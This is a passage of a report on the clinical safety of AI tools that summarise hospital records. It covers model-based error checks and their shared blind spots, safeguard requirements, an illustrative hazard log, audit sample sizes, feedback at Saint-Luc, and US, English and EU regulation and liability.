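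VeriFact checks what a summary contains and OmitEHR looks for what it lacks, so the two would complement each other. Even together, they would not detect an allergy missing from the notes, or the failure to prescribe stomach medicine in the six-day example. They compare a summary with the notes or a clinician's list, and do not assess whether the patient received the right care.

### When models grade other models

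A model judge may make the same mistakes as the summarising model and so fail to notice them. In the VeriFact study, Llama 3.1 both wrote and judged the summaries. In the OmitEHR review, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hospital courses and then checked what they covered. A model that misreads "possible heart attack" as a confirmed diagnosis when writing a summary may misread the same words when checking it.

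CARE has a similar weakness because GPT-5 supplies the labels and the closely related GPT-5-mini supplies the scores. Clinicians who reviewed consultation summaries found sentences with hallucinations that GPT-5 had missed. GPT-5-mini gave 7 of 19 such sentences the highest score for support. The formal guarantee covers only errors that appear in the labels, so an error that both models miss does not count towards the risk.

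Bedi and colleagues simulated this problem by removing hallucination labels from the sentences that GPT-5-mini was most likely to rate as supported. For hospital stays, the share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose from 12.8% to 27.1%, above the 15% target. CARE did better on real labels. With thresholds set from GPT-5's labels, it flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinations (88%) that clinicians identified in a separate set of labels.

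Asking several models to vote can help if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8% of cases.

If the models in a panel are each wrong 10% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time. Real models probably fall somewhere between making identical mistakes and making independent ones. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of summaries of cancer research, found that larger panels accepted fewer hallucinations. Agreement with human experts was highest when four of the five models had to accept a claim. The study used published abstracts, which are much shorter and more consistent than patient records.

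The most direct remedy is to calibrate the checks on labels from clinicians. For CARE, 50 to 100 documents were enough to bring the number of alerts close to that from a larger sample. Clinicians' labels would remove the dependence on GPT-5, but clinicians can disagree about what counts as an error. The two who reviewed OmitEHR's suggestions disagreed on 70 of the 250. Bedi and colleagues compared CARE's alerts on consultations with two clinicians' own lists of omissions. With the same thresholds and summaries, CARE failed to show an average of 6.7% of the omissions one clinician listed, which met its 15% target, but 21.0% of those the other listed.

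## Safety requirements for use in hospitals

Automatic checks and doctors' review both miss some errors in summaries, so a hospital also needs requirements for the tool, how staff test it and the conditions in which doctors use it. Each of the ten requirements below is based on a failure reported in the studies described so far. Researchers have mostly tested whole systems rather than individual safeguards, so the evidence for most of the requirements is indirect.

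| Requirement | Failure behind it | Evidence that it reduces errors |
|---|---|---|
| Show which notes the model read and which it left out | San Diego's tool had room for only a few notes | None, but reasonable |
| Link each statement to its source | Doctors left false statements in drafts they had reviewed | Indirect: Duke's Scout made chart review faster and more complete, but nobody tested it without its links |
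| Copy medicines and allergies from structured data | Discharge documents often list the wrong medicines | None for this step alone |
| Flag likely omissions | Omissions were the most common error in most of the tests | Partial: CARE showed clinicians more omissions, but their edited summaries did not clearly improve |
| Preserve uncertainty | A model kept treating disproved diagnoses as valid | None for this step alone |
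| Label model-written text | Models repeated up to 31% of the diagnoses that researchers had added to notes | None, but labels make errors traceable |
| Test locally, by specialty | Two thirds of drafts were usable in one Stanford pilot and one eighth in another | Indirect: testing lets a hospital fix or reject a poor tool |
| Retest after any change of model or prompt | Hallucinations in 25 consultation notes ranged from 3 to 54, depending on the set-up | Good evidence that set-up matters, though a change can make results worse |
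| Allow time for review | In New York, confabulations remained after three minutes of editing | Indirect: doctors in Kyoto took over six minutes and greatly improved their drafts |
| Report incidents | A false summary in London led to a needless diabetes screening invitation | None for summaries |

The best-supported safeguard is to try several set-ups and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Both the consultation notes and Stanford's MedAgentBrief drafts improved markedly with a better set-up. The other safeguards rest mainly on reasoning, but several are inexpensive. A hospital does not need a trial to justify, for example, telling a doctor that the model never received the cancer specialist's note.

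### What the doctor should see

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, has put some of these safeguards into practice. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that opens inside the hospital's Epic record system. It runs Qwen3-235B, an open model, on the hospital's own server. Doctors use it to summarise records, find facts, draft notes and get suggestions about diagnoses.

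For each question, the software selects up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, with a limit of 50,000 characters (roughly 12,000 tokens), about the length of the notes from one average stay at Columbia. It takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other hospitals. Griot and colleagues assumed that discharge letters contain everything a clinician needs to know about a patient's history, which is risky because these letters often omit pending tests and medicines.

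Each answer lists the documents behind it, which doctors can open, but doctors also need to know what the software left out. One doctor in the pilot had to guess from the answers that the assistant had imaging reports but not pathology reports. The team traced an omission to pathology results that the hospital's data system had indexed incorrectly. A line such as "20 of 212 documents read, no pathology reports found" would have made the gap obvious.

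The assistant also receives allergies, long-term conditions and medicines from structured fields, each with the date it was recorded. The dates help the model identify entries that may be out of date, but it can still change a dose when it writes the text. A safer design has the software insert the medicine and allergy lists directly, so that the model writes only the narrative. The software at Weill Cornell copied medicines this way.

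A copied medication list is only as accurate as its source. For a discharge summary, the software should copy the final discharge prescription, not the admission list, which may be out of date. If the narrative and the list disagree, the software should show the doctor the conflict. It should display an empty allergy field as "not recorded", because "no known allergies" means that somebody asked about allergies.

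A summary should preserve uncertainty by keeping words such as "possible" and naming the test that would settle the question. It should mark an unfinished result as "pending" and give its date. Instructing the model to preserve uncertainty may help, but Liu and colleagues gave that instruction to every model in their experiment, so its effect is unknown.

A label on model-written text should stay in the record after a doctor signs the summary, and show which passages the doctor changed. Software that later summarises the record could then give more weight to the original notes. If someone finds a false diagnosis, staff could also trace the later documents that repeated it.

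### Testing before use and after every change

Averages across a hospital can hide poor results in one specialty, such as the cardiology physicians' ratings in Unell and colleagues' study, so a local test should report results for each department separately. The test should also include long stays and patients who changed teams, because the published comparisons mostly left them out. Some of the reviewers should be family doctors.

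Stanford keeps a test set for each fixed task, such as preparing a summary before a clinic visit. Shah and colleagues rerun it whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. They also periodically extract some of the test patients' data again and compare it with the original. This can reveal a fault outside the model, such as a new type of note that the software fails to collect. They concluded that no test set could cover every request made in the open chat.

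At Saint-Luc, a new model first has to pass MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and some of the hospital's own tasks. Selected physicians then try it on real patients for a fixed period before everyone else gets it. This trial is more useful than the exam questions, which are weak evidence about summaries because they don't require a model to find the latest entry in a long record. The hospital also records which version of the model produced each answer, so staff can trace an error to a particular update.

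A hospital that buys its tool has less control over it. Groningen could not change Epic's prompt, and a customer may not know when a supplier has changed a prompt. A contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or prompt, early enough for the hospital to retest.

### A hazard log for an invented summariser

A hazard log lists the ways a system could harm patients and what its makers and users have done about each one. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to track every hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers. The log below is for an invented discharge summariser, and its risk ratings are only illustrative.

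| | Hazard 1: stopped blood thinner listed as current | Hazard 2: pending result missing | Hazard 3: suspected diagnosis stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Major bleeding | Untreated infection, late cancer diagnosis | Wrong treatment, real illness missed |
| Causes | Copied progress notes; no access to pharmacists' notes | The tool reads notes but not orders; nobody mentioned the test in a note | The model drops "possible"; the note that ruled out the diagnosis did not fit |
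| Controls | Software inserts the discharge prescription and warns if the narrative differs; a pharmacist checks both | Software lists unfinished tests from the laboratory system or prints "none found"; the doctor names who will follow up each one | The prompt keeps qualifiers; each new diagnosis links to the note that confirmed it; the doctor accepts or rejects it |
| Monitoring | Monthly comparison of random summaries with drug charts | Monthly search for late results that summaries did not mention | Monthly check of new diagnoses against the record |
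| Remaining risk | Medium: the prescription itself may be wrong | Low: tests at outside laboratories may not appear | Medium: a doctor who has just taken over may accept a false diagnosis |

Using "doctor reviews the draft" as the control for all three hazards would make the log look complete, but every control would depend on the same tired doctor. Hazard 2 has the strongest control because the laboratory system supplies the list, so the list doesn't depend on the model's output or the doctor's memory.

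### How many summaries to check

Rare errors need far more checking than most hospitals would expect. If a fraction *p* of summaries could cause severe harm, the chance of finding none in *n* random summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 100 summaries without severe harm, the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year could have up to 600 such summaries and still get a clean result from the sample.

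| Random summaries reviewed, none with severe harm | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 1 in 500 summaries, the hospital needs

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/500) ≈ 1,497 reviews.

At 10 minutes each, 1,500 reviews take about 250 hours. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise the error whenever they see it. If they notice only half of such errors, they need about 3,000 reviews.

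Detecting a change in the rate is harder still. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a severe error from 1 in 500 summaries to 1 in 250. A hospital would have to review about 11,700 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Retesting after an update can therefore reveal common errors, but no single hospital can expect it to show that the rate of rare harm is unchanged. Hospitals with the same tool could pool their reviews. They could also track milder errors, which are more frequent but may not rise and fall with the severe ones.

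Audits on this scale are possible. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a model had commented on clinicians' notes between July and September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final notes. In 118 other cases, a risk in the clinician's first notes was entirely absent from the final version. The tool gave advice instead of writing summaries, so its error rates do not apply to summarisation. But a hospital that checked only whether clinicians could reject the advice would have missed the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the final notes.

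### Why user feedback is not enough

Saint-Luc's experience suggests that relying on doctors to report bad summaries as they find them, as many hospitals would prefer to do, does not work for long. In the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians rated 47 of the 815 answers they could rate (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it but left only 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers.

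Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Of the 190 later ratings, 100 were negative. People chose when to rate and left 99% of answers unrated, so the ratings don't show what share of all the answers were bad.

The ratings were also hard to interpret. One doctor gave a thumbs up but commented that the assistant had failed to reproduce the details of an eye operation. Another reported a hallucination because no note mentioned palliative care, but added that the team was in fact considering it. Counting only the thumbs up and thumbs down would have classed the first answer as good and the second as bad.

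Griot and colleagues suggest randomly sampling conversations and using software to look for unsafe answers. About 3,950 of the conversations began with a request for a summary, so a 10% sample would be 395 conversations, a manageable workload of roughly three hours of review a week over the five months. If reviewers found no severe harm in the sample, they could rule out a severe-harm rate above about 0.8%. Stanford already checks a 10% sample of its chat sessions automatically, but clinicians would also need to compare some of the sampled conversations with the patient record to find omissions.

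The hospital can review more of the summaries most likely to contain errors, such as those for long stays or those flagged by an automatic check. It should keep these results separate from the random sample, because including them would exaggerate the overall error rate. Incident reports are still necessary, since a single report can reveal a hazard missing from the log. Family doctors and patients should be able to file them too, because they see the consequences of errors after discharge.

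### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software has to meet four conditions to be excluded:

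- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that summarises written notes probably meets the condition about inputs. The guidance counts discharge summaries and single laboratory results as medical information, but it treats continuous glucose readings as a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. The last condition is harder to meet because a summary that doesn't identify its sources gives a doctor little to review. Links to the sources could therefore matter legally as well as clinically.

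The guidance includes an example similar to a summariser, in which software turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, and a professional then revises and finalises it. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software, but would if it also analysed the image. The agency also oversees software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. A handover tool that added its own forecast of which patients would deteriorate overnight might therefore count as a device, even if it would not without the forecast.

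The law is unsettled on tools that only condense the record and make no recommendations. FDA slides list separate exclusions for electronic patient records and for software that stores or displays data. A vendor could argue that a summary is just another way to display the record. An opponent could reply that a model, unlike display software, determines which facts to leave out. The FDA's guidance is also not binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including a senior senator, thought it added conditions that were not in the law and held back new products.

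In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools locally, train staff and report AI incidents confidentially.

### Rules in England

England has two safety standards that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while DCB0160 requires hospitals and other care organisations to assess and manage the risks of putting a system into use. A summariser's hazard log would therefore have two parts, one from the supplier, based on its knowledge of the model, and one from the hospital, based on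 its knowledge of the wards.

According to the review, health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which means taking them seriously and having a good reason to depart from them. This wording is more exact than that of NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, which calls the standards legally required. Parliament has since allowed for stricter standards, with a duty to comply from July 2025 and an extension to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the current standards, which date from 2018.

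NHS England accepts that those versions do not adequately cover AI. Focus groups of manufacturers, care organisations and safety officers wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, with stricter rules for riskier products. They also said that monitoring is weak after a product goes into use, which is where Saint-Luc had trouble. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

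Whether a summariser is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, using generative AI to summarise is likely to make a product a medical device. The same reasoning could apply to a tool that summarises old notes, but the guidance was not written for one. Manufacturers of medical devices usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. The AI and Digital Regulations Service states that they must also meet DCB0129.

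### Rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker's stated purpose also determines whether software is a medical device. A hospital might use a summariser to decide on treatment even if the vendor describes it as a way to save typing.

Saint-Luc classified its assistant as a class IIa medical device, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and notified the Belgian medicines agency under a rule that lets hospitals make devices for their own use. This is a useful precedent, but it does not settle whether a tool that only summarises records is a medical device. Users asked Saint-Luc's assistant for possible diagnoses in a quarter of the pilot conversations, and suggesting diagnoses is much closer to the usual idea of what a medical device does.

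The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A medical device that uses AI falls into this group if it needs an independent assessment before sale, as most devices in class IIa and above do. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and sets these dates:

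| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of text-generating systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as some uses in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

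As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to a summariser that is a medical device. A system already on the market by August 2028 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, will have to comply even without such a change.

The duty to mark AI-generated text has just taken effect for older products. It exempts tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input, and a vendor might claim that a summary qualifies. The mark only has to be machine-readable, so it may not help a doctor unless the hospital's software displays it and keeps it after editing.

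The new law also narrows the meaning of "safety component", a category that can make an AI system high-risk when it is part of a regulated product. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency no longer count, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a component still counts if its failure would endanger people's health. A summary that omits an allergy could do that, so a summariser could still count, although vendors may say that it serves only convenience or efficiency.

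The larger dispute is whether medical devices should have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting them, while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry's trade body MedTech Europe, supports the change. It argues that device law already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, so a second procedure would repeat the work without making patients safer.

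The standing committee of European doctors' organisations, CPME (2026), disagrees and wants to keep the AI Act's present requirements, including those on transparency, accuracy and user training. It says the Act already allows manufacturers to avoid duplication and that further guidance could deal with the rest. For summarisers, the doctors' case looks stronger on training and oversight in the hospital, because a device assessment concentrates on the product, but the industry's case is stronger where both laws require the same technical file.

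The July 2026 law kept the two sets of rules in parallel, and MedTech Europe has moved its campaign to the revision of the device regulation. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament planned to vote on that revision in December.

### Who answers for an error

These safety rules don't specify who must compensate a patient when a doctor signs a false summary. Hospitals tend to place responsibility on the clinician. Saint-Luc made its assistant optional and said it left clinical responsibilities unchanged, and Stanford trains users to verify the output. After the false diabetes record in London, the NHS spokesman blamed human error. Vendors have a similar interest in calling their product's output a draft.

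There is a good argument for holding doctors responsible for the summaries they sign. The doctor knows the patient, can open the record and is the last person able to stop an error. Without that responsibility, doctors would have less reason to read what they sign.

But the argument assumes the doctor had a fair chance to find the mistake. If the software cut off the pharmacist's note without indicating that it had done so, the supplier or the hospital was in a better position to prevent the harm. If managers allowed three minutes for a review that needs ten, the hospital shares the blame. A hazard log could be important evidence in such a case, because it records which failures the supplier and the hospital knew about and what they decided to do about them.

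The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient could also claim against the manufacturer of a defective summariser without proving negligence, but would still have to show that the summary was defective and caused the injury. This may be difficult if a doctor edited and signed the summary and the hospital did not keep the original draft.
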